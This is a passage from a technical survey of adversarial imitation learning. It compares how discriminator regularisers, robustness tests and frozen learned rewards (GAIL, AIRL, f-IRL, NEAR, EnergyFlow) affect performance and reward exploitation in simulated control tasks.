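The variational discriminator bottleneck, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, restricts how much the discriminator can know about each input. An encoder first turns the input x into a random code z, and the discriminator sees only z. The training loss adds

β · ( E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))] − I_c ).

KL measures how far the distribution of codes for x is from a standard normal distribution, and I_c is the information budget. Training raises β when the average KL exceeds I_c and lowers β when the average is below I_c.

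Unlike a slope limit, the bottleneck lets the reward jump between almost identical inputs, although the limited information keeps the jump moderate. Suppose the code z is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for expert data and −1 for learner data. Each input then uses 0.5 nats of information. The two sets of codes overlap, so even the best discriminator classifies only 84% of them correctly. Its logit is 2z, which is 2 at the centre of the expert's codes and −2 at the centre of the learner's. But two almost identical inputs can still have codes centred on +1 and −1 without exceeding the information budget. In this respect, the bottleneck resembles reward clipping more than a Lipschitz bound.

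Blondé and colleagues left the bottleneck out of their comparison, preferring simpler methods. They also cite a result that it amounts to a form of label smoothing. If so, their experiments give reason to doubt that it could replace the gradient penalty in SAM, where label smoothing alone was not enough. This evidence is indirect, because they smoothed labels by a fixed random amount, while the bottleneck adapts to the data. The wide search did not include the bottleneck either.

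### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Chirra and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games. They mainly studied the formula that turns the discriminator's logit into a reward, but they also tested GAIL with five choices of discriminator regularisation. They trained the policy with PPO, an on-policy method, and took the regulariser settings from the wide search by Orsini and colleagues. In the results below, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The entropy bonus rewards the discriminator for uncertain predictions.

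| Regulariser | Asterix | Breakout | Space Invaders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

GAIL did best on average with no regulariser, but only because of its score on Asterix. The gradient penalty improved the score on Space Invaders and perhaps on Breakout, where the difference is about as large as the measurement error. The entropy bonus does not limit the slope directly, yet it gave almost the same scores as the gradient penalty on all three games, which is evidence against a special role for slope limits.

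Spectral normalisation was best in the wide search but worst here. The settings came from tasks with continuous movements, whereas a MinAtar state is a grid of zeros and ones. Moving a ball by one cell changes two entries, a distance of √2. With a logit slope of at most 1, the discriminator's logit can change by at most 1.41, even if that one cell is the difference between catching the ball and losing. If D is 0.5 for one of these states, it can be at most 0.80 for the other.

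The reward formula also made a large difference. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose and combine formulas in an evolutionary search, which tested 200 candidates on Space Invaders. The winner, which they call DAIL, is

reward = 0.5 · sigmoid(z) · (tanh(z) + 1),

where z is the logit. With this reward, the average score under spectral normalisation rose from 0.32 to 0.80. One likely reason is that the new formula makes better use of a flat discriminator. Between logits of −1 and 1, GAIL's reward grows about fourfold, while DAIL's grows about twentyfold. The reward also stays between 0 and 1, which the researchers think helps to stabilise training. Under the gradient penalty, DAIL averaged 0.85 against GAIL's 0.73. An experiment that tests a slope limit with only one reward formula can therefore give a misleading picture of it.

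Other recent results are more limited. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024) learns no separate reward, so it applies a gradient penalty to a Q network instead. It reports that the difference between Q on expert data and Q on other data then converges stably, which supports smoothing as a way to steady training but does not test a smooth reward. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation appeared to improve stability and performance, but notes that it did not test every such implementation choice for statistical significance. In the traffic experiments of *DecompGAIL* (2025), gradient penalties modestly helped a weak method but reduced the overall realism of a better one.

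The gradient penalty has become a standard point of comparison. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), for instance, uses it as the main regularised baseline when evaluating a different penalty. Chirra and colleagues use it by default in their experiments, even though GAIL's average on MinAtar was higher without it.

The most robust finding is that on-policy learners can often do without a slope limit and sometimes learn better without one. The wide search contradicted the strong form of the claim that off-policy learners need one, although an untuned learner may well fail without some regulariser. None of the comparisons from 2024 to 2026 repeats the SAM experiment with a tuned discriminator and matched slopes, so they do not show whether slope limits have any advantage of their own in off-policy learning. The best regulariser clearly depends on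 the task, the input scaling and the reward formula.

### What the final score cannot tell

Nearly all these experiments report the simulator's own score, which shows whether the learner succeeded at the task. We cannot tell from a low score why the learner failed, because a policy can score badly in two different ways.

Suppose two hopper policies both end training with a tenth of the expert's simulator score. In the first run, the discriminator's output D averages 0.05 on the learner's steps and 0.95 on the expert's, so GAIL's reward is about 0.05 per step for the learner and 3.0 for the expert. The reward correctly ranks the expert higher, but the policy has failed to optimise it. In the second run, D is 0.9 on the learner's steps and 0.5 on the expert's, which gives rewards of 2.3 and 0.69. This policy has optimised its reward successfully, but the reward wrongly ranks the learner above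 the expert. Only the second run is reward exploitation, and the simulator score alone can't distinguish it from the first.

Blondé and colleagues explain SAM's failure without the penalty as an optimisation problem, in which sharp reward peaks disrupt the learning of Q and the policy. Their results fit this explanation but do not rule out that the policy exploits errors in the reward. Adversarial training normally corrects a falsely high reward, but stored data can slow the correction. If the store holds 100,000 steps and the policy discovered the false peak in the last 1,000, only about 1% of the learner data in each discriminator update comes from the new behaviour.

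In a side experiment, Blondé and colleagues replaced the adversarial reward with random expert distillation, which trains a reward on the demonstrations in advance and then leaves it unchanged. This reward encourages the policy to stay in situations that resemble the expert's. In every environment, the policy settled into mediocre behaviour, staying upright until time ran out. Blondé and colleagues attribute this to a reward that was almost the same for all behaviour sufficiently close to the expert's, which left the policy no incentive to improve. The fault lay in the reward rather than in the policy's optimisation of it, and a slope limit would not have made the reward distinguish good behaviour from mediocre behaviour.

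Few imitation papers plot learned and true return together, and such a plot is hard to interpret in adversarial training because the reward changes every round. Learned return may rise because the policy improved or because the discriminator began to give higher rewards for the same behavior. To tell these apart, researchers could save the policy and discriminator at several points in training, then score the expert and every saved policy with each saved discriminator. Exploitation would appear as policies that score above the expert on the learned reward but below it on the true reward. Repeating this with and without a Lipschitz limit would show whether the limit makes such cases less common or only helps the policy learn.

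A high simulator score does not always mean good imitation. In the MinAtar results, GAIL with weight decay scored 1.44 on Asterix, well above the expert. GAIL's bias towards long episodes may have raised the score without making the learner play more like the expert. With human demonstrations, accurate imitation can also lower the score. In the door task, the simulator gives its highest reward when the door is fully open, but Orsini and colleagues point out that a human demonstrator might stop slightly earlier.

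## Tests under noise, changed dynamics and flawed demonstrations

The ablations tested policies in the environment where they had trained, with exact sensor readings and demonstrations that mostly came from well-trained policies. Other experiments change one of these conditions to test whether imitation still works. Researchers describe success in any of them as robustness, but bad demonstrations can make the learned reward wrong, while sensor noise at test time does not change it.

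### Noisy sensors

Memarian and colleagues trained GAIL with and without their perturbation penalty, which is based on the nearby state that changes the discriminator's output most. They trained on the two-legged walker, the hopper and the half-cheetah for 15 million steps each. At test time they added Gaussian noise to every feature of the state. The noise level is the standard deviation per feature, so a level of 0.1 typically moves the hopper's 11-feature state by a distance of about 0.33, and the 17-feature states of the walker and half-cheetah by about 0.41.

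The results are curves of performance against noise level, without a table of returns. Policies trained with a constrained discriminator outperformed plain GAIL under noise on all three bodies. They also outperformed a second baseline that added noise during training, but only to the discriminator's inputs. This is a weak baseline because its policy never trained on noisy readings.

The benefit also depended on how the researchers measured perturbations. The results above use Euclidean length. When the researchers instead limited the largest change in any single feature, constraining the discriminator did not help on the half-cheetah.

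To check that the policies had become less sensitive, Memarian and colleagues sampled 3,840 states from 30 runs of 128 steps and moved each state a fixed distance in a random direction. They measured sensitivity as the Jeffreys divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after the move, divided by the distance. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Policies that were less sensitive at a given distance also performed better under noise of about that size.

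This measure depends on how random the policy is as well as how sensitive it is to noise. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the Jeffreys divergence is the squared difference in means divided by σ². A shift of 0.1 in the average action gives a divergence of 1 when σ is 0.1, but 0.25 when σ is 0.2. A policy can therefore lower its score by acting more randomly, even if its average action reacts to noise as strongly as before.

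A higher curve does not prove greater tolerance of noise either. If the penalty only improved training, the policy would score higher without noise and could stay ahead as noise increased, even while losing just as many points. The lower measured sensitivity makes this explanation less likely, but comparing the share of performance lost at each noise level would be a better test.

In separate runs, Memarian and colleagues constrained the policy instead of the discriminator. The penalty works the same way but uses the nearby state where the policy's action distribution changes most. This time the noise-trained baseline's policy trained on noisy observations, so the comparison was fairer. The constrained policy still significantly outperformed both baselines on all three bodies, over a wide range of noise levels and under both ways of measuring perturbations.

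None of these runs used the ordinary gradient penalty or spectral normalisation, so it is unclear whether the new penalty is any better than either. Memarian and colleagues accept that without noise, dropout and weight decay do as well as Lipschitz methods. They argue that smoothness becomes vital once there is noise, but they did not test dropout or weight decay with noise.

The experiments also include no deliberate error in the reward, and tolerance to noise does not protect against one. Suppose the robot on the ten-metre track steers towards the false peak at 3.5 metres by covering half the remaining distance at each step. This policy is smooth, since a sensor error of 5 centimetres changes the step by only 2.5 centimetres. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the robot typically stays within about 3 centimetres of the peak. It still collects an average learned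 reward of about 3.9 per step, compared with 1 at the far end, while its true reward stays at about 0.35. The policy would score as almost perfectly robust on a test that compares true performance with and without noise.

### Constraining the policy instead of the reward

Limiting the policy addresses sensor noise more directly than limiting the reward. If the policy's average action has a Lipschitz constant of 2, a reading that is off by 0.1 changes that action by at most 0.2, whatever the reward and the dynamics. A limit on the reward affects the action only through the action values and then the choice of action.

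*Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies* (Chaudhary and Ravindran, 2021) proves that a smooth reward leads to a smooth policy if the dynamics do not amplify small changes too much. The proof also assumes that similar action values always produce similar actions, which is false where a small change in those values changes which action is best.

They added penalties on both the reward and the policy to on-policy GAIL and ran it on five tasks. To measure the policy's sensitivity, they searched near each state on its path for the steepest change in the average action, then averaged the results. This is closer to a Lipschitz constant than Memarian and colleagues' measure, because the policy's randomness does not affect it. Together, the penalties lowered sensitivity from 117 to 36 on the two-legged walker and from 12.9 to 7.8 on the hopper, and raised the average return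 on all five tasks.

Chaudhary and Ravindran trained the hopper with different weights on the two penalties to separate their effects. The table gives the policy's resulting sensitivity.

| Weight on policy penalty | No reward penalty | Reward penalty 0.001 | Reward penalty 0.1 | Reward penalty 1 | Reward penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| 0.001 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
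| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The reward penalty alone did not make the policy less sensitive to its inputs. It lowered sensitivity by 13 to 17% when combined with a weak policy penalty, but made no difference when combined with a stronger one. Yet the highest return, 3,715, came from a run with the reward penalty alone, while the best smooth policy scored 3,643. These results fit the view that a smooth reward mainly helps training, while constraining the policy reduces its sensitivity.

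The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one task, and plain GAIL's sensitivity on the hopper is 12.9 in the main comparison but 67.7 in this table, although neither run used a penalty, so a difference of 15% means little. Only the effect of the stronger policy penalty is clearly large enough to take seriously.

The result also does not directly contradict Memarian and colleagues, because the two reward penalties measure different things. Memarian and colleagues change the state and keep the action fixed. Chaudhary and Ravindran's formula, as written, keeps the state fixed and replaces the action with the one the policy would choose in a nearby state, so the reward can still change sharply from one state to the next. Chaudhary and Ravindran also did not test their policies with noisy sensors.

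Constraining the policy can help even when there is no learned reward. Memarian and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues in which smoothing policies and Q functions improved both robustness and sample efficiency in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer supplies the reward. In 2024, Chen and colleagues applied a Lipschitz constraint to the policies of humanoid robots. *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (Sonigra and Kumar, 2026) describes such policies as a differentiable alternative to the task-specific reward terms engineers otherwise use to encourage smooth movement.

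Sonigra and Kumar, whose method smooths a learned model of the environment, prefer local limits to global ones. They argue that a global limit can be too restrictive, because a network's slope may be steepest for inputs it rarely or never receives. This argument holds for sensor noise, since slightly wrong readings stay close to ordinary states, but it is weak for reward exploitation, because optimizing the reward may lead the policy to those unfamiliar inputs.

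### Dynamics that differ between expert and learner

A learner often trains in a simulator that does not quite match the expert's environment. Imitation can then fail even if the learner copies the demonstrations perfectly. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example with two final states, a good one with a reward of 1 at every step and a bad one with a reward of −1. The right action always leads to the good state in the learner's environment, but it sometimes leads to the bad state in the expert's.

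If it fails 10% of the time, 10% of the demonstrations end in the bad state even though the expert always chooses correctly. A learner that reproduces this distribution of states has to choose the wrong action 10% of the time. At γ = 0.99, its return is 79.2 instead of the possible 99.

A Lipschitz limit on the critic would not fix this. The learner's distribution of states equals the expert's, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is already zero under any metric on states, and minimising it gives no signal for changing the policy.

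For the general case, Viano and colleagues prove that the mismatch costs the learner a return of at most

γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and d measures how much the two environments differ. To calculate d, the differences in the probabilities of all next states are added up for each state and action, and the largest total is taken. In the example, d is 0.2 and the bound is 1,980, but the actual loss is 19.8. The example confirms only that the loss can grow in proportion to d, although the paper calls the bound tight.

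Their remedy is an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability during training and chooses the worst action. In the example, an opponent that acts 10% of the time causes as many failures as the expert suffered, so the learner can match the demonstrations while always choosing correctly itself. In grid worlds with random slips, the ordinary method got worse as the mismatch grew, while opponent training stayed closer to the best achievable return. Opponent training sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise, because it made the policy too cautious.

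Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to adversarial imitation in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, adding an opponent to a version of GAIL whose discriminator receives pairs of successive states but no actions. The learner received ten demonstrations from simulated robots with standard mass and joint friction. It trained on robots with one of these properties scaled by a factor between 0.5 and 2, then was tested on the standard robot without further training.

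Across five tasks, opponent training transferred better than plain training. It also did better when the researchers changed the mass or friction again at test time. Each result averages only three random seeds. The researchers chose the opponent's strength for each mismatch by testing finished policies in the target environment, which gave their method some information that plain training lacked. They checked for bias from this choice in a separate two-dimensional task and found none.

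Both experiments measure whether a trained policy works after the dynamics change. They compare training with and without an opponent but do not vary a slope limit. They also do not train a new policy on the learned reward in the changed environment, which would test the reward itself.

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) considers a version of GAIL with the standard gradient penalty. This penalty alone seems unlikely to solve the problem of changed dynamics, because it does not specify which differences between the learner and the expert the discriminator should ignore. If the learner's body is twice as heavy as the expert's and never reaches the expert's speed, the discriminator can distinguish them by speed alone. The penalty makes the reward rise more gradually, but it still rises towards speeds that the heavier body cannot reach.

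### Flawed demonstrations

Flawed demonstrations come closest to testing a wrong reward, because the discriminator learns to treat bad behaviour as expert behaviour. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) combined 10,000 state-action pairs from a well-trained policy with up to 7,500 pairs from five worse policies. The tasks were versions of the half-cheetah, hopper, two-legged walker and ant. Every discriminator had a gradient penalty with a weight of 10, and one variant of GAIL replaced the usual classification loss with a Wasserstein loss.

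Performance fell as the share of bad data grew, for ordinary GAIL and the Wasserstein variant alike. Theory predicts this, because both methods train the learner to match the whole mixture of good and bad data. On the half-cheetah, the good policy scored 2,500 and the five worse policies averaged 180. At the highest noise rate, about 43% of the pairs came from the worse policies, so a learner that matched the data perfectly would score only about 1,500. Its Wasserstein distance from the data would be zero, as in the example with mismatched dynamics, so a slope limit would not help.

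The Wasserstein variant also did very poorly on the walker and the ant with clean data. The paper attributes this to the variant's loss having no lower bound, which may let the discriminator's outputs become extremely large. The paper suggests that the variant needs strong regularisation, but it already had the gradient penalty.

A standard gradient penalty therefore did not prevent bad demonstrations from hurting performance. It may have reduced the damage, but every discriminator had the same penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether performance would have fallen faster without one. A better test would vary the penalty's weight and the share of bad data together. The penalty's benefit should grow as the data get worse if it protects against wrong rewards, but should be about as large with clean data if it mainly steadies training.

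The paper's own method, RIL-Co, tries to identify the bad data by training two classifiers on separate halves of the demonstrations. Each classifier picks out the pairs in its own half that look least like the expert's, and the other classifier then trains on those pairs as examples of bad behaviour. RIL-Co also uses a symmetric loss, in which the losses for labelling an example as expert and as non-expert add up to a constant. This limits the effect of wrong labels, as long as more than half of the demonstrations are good.

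RIL-Co did best when the noise rate was 20% or higher. With clean data, GAIL tended to do better, perhaps because RIL-Co's classifiers sometimes rejected good demonstrations. RIL-Co performed worse when the researchers replaced either its symmetric loss or the exchange of labels between its classifiers. RIL-Co and the GAIL variants used the same gradient penalty, so the penalty alone cannot explain RIL-Co's advantage.

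The kind of flaw also matters. VILD, another method in the comparison, assumes that bad demonstrations are expert actions with Gaussian noise added. It did poorly with data from worse policies, even at a noise rate of 10%. When the researchers instead added Gaussian noise to expert actions on the ant task, VILD did about as well as RIL-Co.

Xiao and colleagues learned a smooth Wasserstein reward, but they varied the amount of expert data and not its quality, so their results don't show whether a smooth reward protects against flawed demonstrations either.

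Limiting how much the reward changes between updates may help with some errors. Han and colleagues report that their method, which applies such a limit, tolerated suboptimal data better than an earlier regularised method. In a two-dimensional example, a learner that took small enough steps towards an unreliable estimate of the expert eventually got closer to the real expert than the estimate was.

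Small steps average out errors that vary between rounds. But an error that has the same direction in every round will remain, because the method converges to a kind of average of its estimates. A fixed share of bad demonstrations can cause such an error.

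## Tests that train a new policy on a fixed learned reward

A more direct test of reward errors is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy with the true reward. Adversarial training would soon flatten the false peak at 3.5 metres on the track once a policy found it, but in a frozen reward the peak stays, and the new policy has its whole training run to find it.

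A new policy also visits states that the discriminator has not been trained on for a long time. For example, a simulated robot falls constantly when it starts learning to walk, and the discriminator learns to score falls low. Several hundred rounds later the robot rarely falls, so on-policy GAIL's batches contain few falls and the loss no longer keeps their score low. A new policy trained on the resulting reward also falls at first, so its early training depends on those scores.

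### Why GAIL's final discriminator makes a poor reward

When the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 wherever either has data, so GAIL's reward is 0.69 at all those points. This constant reward has a Lipschitz constant of 0 there, the lowest possible, but it contains no information about the task.

Away from the data, both occupancies are zero and D has no ideal value. Suppose the expert and the learner both start at the far end of the track, at 10 metres, and stay there. The logit is 0 at that point, and the data do not constrain it anywhere else. Even if its slope is at most 1 per metre, it can be as high as 6.5 at 3.5 metres, which would give a reward of 6.5 per step there, compared with 0.69 at 10 metres. A new policy would earn more learned reward by moving there. The slope limit caps this error, but the correct behaviour has no reward advantage to outweigh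 it.

In practice, training stops before the policy matches the expert perfectly, so the discriminator keeps some information about the last policy's remaining mistakes. That information is still a poor guide for training a new policy, which makes different mistakes.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that a usable reward remains when it reaches 0.5. Their method, AIRL, computes

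D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the current policy's known probability of the action, and the network learns only f. When the policy matches the expert, D = 0.5 requires e^f to equal the expert's own action probability. If the expert turns left 90% of the time in some state, f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for right. D is flat, but f still favours the expert's choice.

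This f depends on the environment as well as the task, since it rewards whatever the expert did there. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split it into

f = g(s) + γh(next state) − h(s),

where g reads only the state and h absorbs any shaping. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and chains of shared predecessor states link all the states. The proof assumes that training reaches its ideal solution.

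Researchers tested whether a learned reward transfers by learning it in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only reward matched the true one. After the researchers redrew the transitions, a new policy trained on that reward was still optimal, while one trained on a reward that also depended on the action did only slightly better than random.

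In one maze, the path to the goal passed to the left of a wall during training and to the right at test time. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. When the reward also depended on actions, it favoured the old path, which was now blocked. A Lipschitz limit would not correct this kind of error, because a reward can change gradually and still be higher along the wrong path.

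The hardest test used a simulated four-legged ant that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two of its legs, so it needed a new gait. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. AIRL's reward was therefore useful in the new body, but we can't tell from the true score alone whether the policy fell short because it exploited errors in the reward or because it failed to optimise it. A policy that GAIL had trained on the healthy ant scored −58.8 when moved to the new body. It wasn't retrained on GAIL's frozen reward, so its score doesn't measure how exploitable that reward was.

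Restricting the reward to states also had a cost in ordinary imitation. On the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with actions and 892 without them.

### Does AIRL's reward really stay fixed?

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, explain why AIRL's reward can outlast its policy when GAIL's cannot. An adversarial reward such as the log of the ratio ρ_expert/ρ_policy is valid only for the policy that produced the data. If the policy changes a lot in one update, the reward no longer points towards the expert. They add the log-probability of the old policy π̃:

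reward = log( ρ_expert(s, a) / ρ_π̃(s, a) ) + log π̃(a|s).

The new policy maximises this reward plus a bonus for randomness. Arenz and Neumann prove that any improvement on this objective, however large the update, brings the policy's occupancy closer to the expert's in reverse KL divergence. The proof assumes a perfect estimate of the ratio. When π̃ matches the expert, the reward's first term is zero and its second is the log-probability of the expert's action. In the example with the 90% left turns, a new policy that maximises this reward with a randomness bonus of weight 1 again turns left 90% of the time. AIRL's f learns exactly this sum, so they classify AIRL as a non-adversarial method.

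Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, derive the same expression for f but object that it contains the current policy, so f is not a stationary reward. Each description is correct at a different stage. Before the policy matches the expert, f includes a correction for states the policy visits too often or too rarely. This correction disappears at a perfect match, but training rarely gets that far. Neither argument establishes the value of f in unvisited states. Arenz and Neumann's experiments compare methods that learn from recorded data alone, so they do not test a frozen reward.

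### Rewards that stop moving without going flat

Ni and colleagues use a discriminator only to estimate how often the expert visits each state relative to the learner. A separate network holds the reward r. In one version of their method, the update to its weights θ follows

cov( Σ ρ_expert(s)/ρ_policy(s), Σ ∇_θ r(s) ),

where each sum runs over the states of one trajectory and the covariance compares trajectories. The update raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner does. When the two match, the ratio is 1 everywhere, the first sum is the same for every trajectory and the covariance is zero. The reward then stops changing but keeps the shape it has acquired.

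They trained this reward on a single demonstration, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch with SAC, an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for acting randomly. They repeated the test with a reward learned by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach that raises the reward on the expert's states and lowers it on the learner's. The table compares these new policies with those trained while the reward was still changing. Each number is the policy's true return as a fraction of the expert's, and the f-IRL rows average three versions of f-IRL.

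| Method | Policy | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Trained with the reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum entropy | New, frozen reward | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | Trained with the reward | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | New, frozen reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

The new policies that SAC trained on the frozen rewards did about as well as the old ones or better. They should have done worse if the rewards had contained high false peaks that SAC could easily reach. This is the strongest evidence here that a learned reward can still work when a new policy is trained on it from scratch, although it comes from the same environments, the same learning algorithm and only three seeds.

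Ni and colleagues applied weight decay to the reward networks and clipped their output to between −10 and 10. They list no gradient penalty or spectral normalisation. A reward can therefore be reusable without an explicit slope limit, though weight decay may have kept the slopes moderate, and nobody measured them.

In the same study, a new policy trained on AIRL's frozen reward scored −0.03 of the expert's return on the half-cheetah, the only task where this was tried. This mostly reflects failed training, because the study's version of AIRL had already failed at ordinary imitation, reaching 0.19 of the expert's return on the half-cheetah and almost nothing on the other three bodies. Fu and colleagues had reported near-expert imitation using AIRL with a different policy learner.

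On the disabled ant, f-IRL's reward led to a score of 141.1 and the maximum entropy reward to 145.5, close to AIRL's published 130.3 and again far below 315.5. Reusing the reward in the original body worked much better than reusing it in a changed one. (Ni and colleagues list GAIL's score as −29.9, but in Fu and colleagues' paper that number belongs to the maze.)

They also used a learned reward as a hint instead of a replacement for the task reward. A point had to cross a square room and reach a tiny region in the far corner worth 1, while two other corners offered 0.1. SAC alone always settled for one of the smaller prizes. The researchers learned a reward r̂ from an imaginary expert that covers the room evenly, then trained on

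task reward + λ(γr̂(next state) − r̂(current state)).

The added term is potential-based shaping, so errors in r̂ can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. The method solved the task over a wider range of settings with f-IRL's reward than with GAIL's final discriminator, whose rewards did not encourage even coverage of the room. Shaping protects against exploitation better than a slope limit does, but it requires a true task reward, which imitation learning usually lacks.

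### Learning the reward before the policy

Another group of methods trains the reward on demonstrations alone and freezes it before the policy starts to learn. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) add random noise to pairs of successive expert states and train a network to assign each noisy pair a number, called its energy. The training makes the energy's gradient point back towards the original pair. The energy serves as the reward and, with the sign they use, is highest near the demonstrations.

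For a single demonstrated pair and noise of standard deviation σ, the ideal energy at distance d is −d²/(2σ²) plus a constant. This energy has no jumps, but it has no global Lipschitz constant because the magnitude of its slope, d/σ², grows with distance. Diwan and colleagues use "smooth" to mean that the reward has informative gradients across the space, not that its maximum slope is small.

The noise helps with false peaks because it spreads training points in every direction around the demonstrations, including directions that neither the expert nor the learner has tried. A gradient penalty on the lines between expert and learner data doesn't cover those directions. But noise with σ = 1 almost never produces a point ten units away along any one feature, so the network is again extrapolating there.

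NEAR learns the energy at several noise levels. Policy training starts with a wide, blurred version and moves to a narrower one when the average reward has risen by a set percentage, or back to a wider one if it has fallen. The reward for the policy therefore changes during training, even though the networks are frozen. It also changes because the method subtracts the policy's recent average reward and then applies a tanh function.

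Diwan and colleagues used a simulated humanoid to compare NEAR with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a GAIL-like method for animated characters. They trained each method five times per task. The pose error below measures how much the humanoid's posture differs from the recorded human motion.

| Motion | Recorded clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
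| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR and AMP performed about equally with plenty of clips, but AMP was clearly better with only one. In four of the six tasks, NEAR was closer to the human recordings on a measure of how smoothly the body moves. Diwan and colleagues attribute the single-clip results to NEAR having to learn a whole distribution from very little data, while AMP only has to classify. A fixed, gradual reward therefore doesn't help if it describes the demonstrations badly.

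One ablation kept the noise level constant at about 9.2. Pose error was 0.49 for walking and 0.62 for running, practically the same as with changing levels. For the crane pose, it rose from 0.94 with changing levels to 1.38 with a constant level, but with a standard deviation of 0.8 across runs. In the full method, the reward often dropped when the noise level changed, because the policy's movements now lay outside the region that the narrower energy covered. A reward that changes during training can therefore cause problems even when every version of it is smooth.

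Mu and colleagues introduced score-matching motion priors (SMP) in 2025. SMP computes rewards with a diffusion model, a network trained to identify the noise added to its examples. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes the procedure. The model is first trained on human motion with noise added at random strengths, then frozen. During policy training, SMP adds noise to the policy's own motion at a fixed set of strengths. The better the frozen model identifies that noise, the more the motion resembles the model's training data and the higher the reward.

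*FMP* (2026) notes that the frozen model can be reused across tasks. The policy trained for each new task can then exploit the same reward errors, although a separate task reward also guides it. *FMP*'s own method computes an explicit reference motion from the policy's recent movement and rewards the policy for following it. Engineers can inspect and adjust this reference, and inspecting it may reveal some errors that a single reward number would hide.

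### Blurring a frozen reward

EnergyFlow learns a reward over actions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, assume that the expert picks actions in proportion to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action value including the expected randomness bonus and α sets how random the expert is. The gradient of the expert's log-probability with respect to the action is then the gradient of Q divided by α. A network that learns to remove noise from expert actions learns this gradient. EnergyFlow makes it the slope of a single energy function E, so that

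E(s, a) = −Q(s, a)/α + c(s),

with an unknown c for each state.

Ji and colleagues prove that if the learned gradient is wrong by at most η everywhere, the learned preference between two actions in the same state is wrong by at most η times the distance between them. With η = 0.1 and actions 2 apart, the error is at most 0.2. This result resembles the off-data error bound, but it assumes a limit on the error in the gradient rather than on the gradient itself. They call this condition mild because networks with bounded weights are Lipschitz. Being Lipschitz can keep η finite on a bounded set of actions, but it doesn't make η small for actions the expert never took.

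The unknown c(s) is a more serious problem, because a policy could seek out states where c(s) makes the reward high. To remove it, they subtract the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state, which cancels c(s) exactly. They then trained SAC for 200,000 steps on two simulated robot-arm tasks. With the raw energy reward, performance plateaued early, which they attribute to the policy staying in common states. The centred reward performed nearly as well as a hand-designed reward, and adding a signal for task success worked best.

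Centring can introduce its own error. Suppose α is 1 and the best action is worth 10 both in a safe state and at the edge of a cliff. Random actions are worth 9 on average in the safe state, so the best action there earns a centred reward of 1. At the cliff edge they are worth 0 on average, so the best action earns 10. This reward therefore encourages a policy to stay at the cliff edge, even if the energy is perfectly smooth and accurate.

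One of their sensitivity tests comes close to varying the smoothness of a frozen reward. The network learns energies at many noise levels, and the researchers changed the level t at which they read the reward. At level t, the noise added to the actions has a standard deviation of 0.01^(1−t) · 10^t, in units of each action feature's standard deviation.

| Level t | Noise added | Success on the Square task |
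|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 94.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 95.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 78.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 72.6% |

For an expert that always takes the same action, the reward at t = 0.5 would be about 1,000 times less steep than at t = 0.001, yet the more blurred reward did worse. Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, because success fell by 7 points between 0.001 and 0.01, where the noise hardly changed. The blur also affects only actions, so the reward may still change sharply from state to state. But the result does not support the idea that a flatter frozen reward is safer.

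### Is it the smoothness or the stillness?

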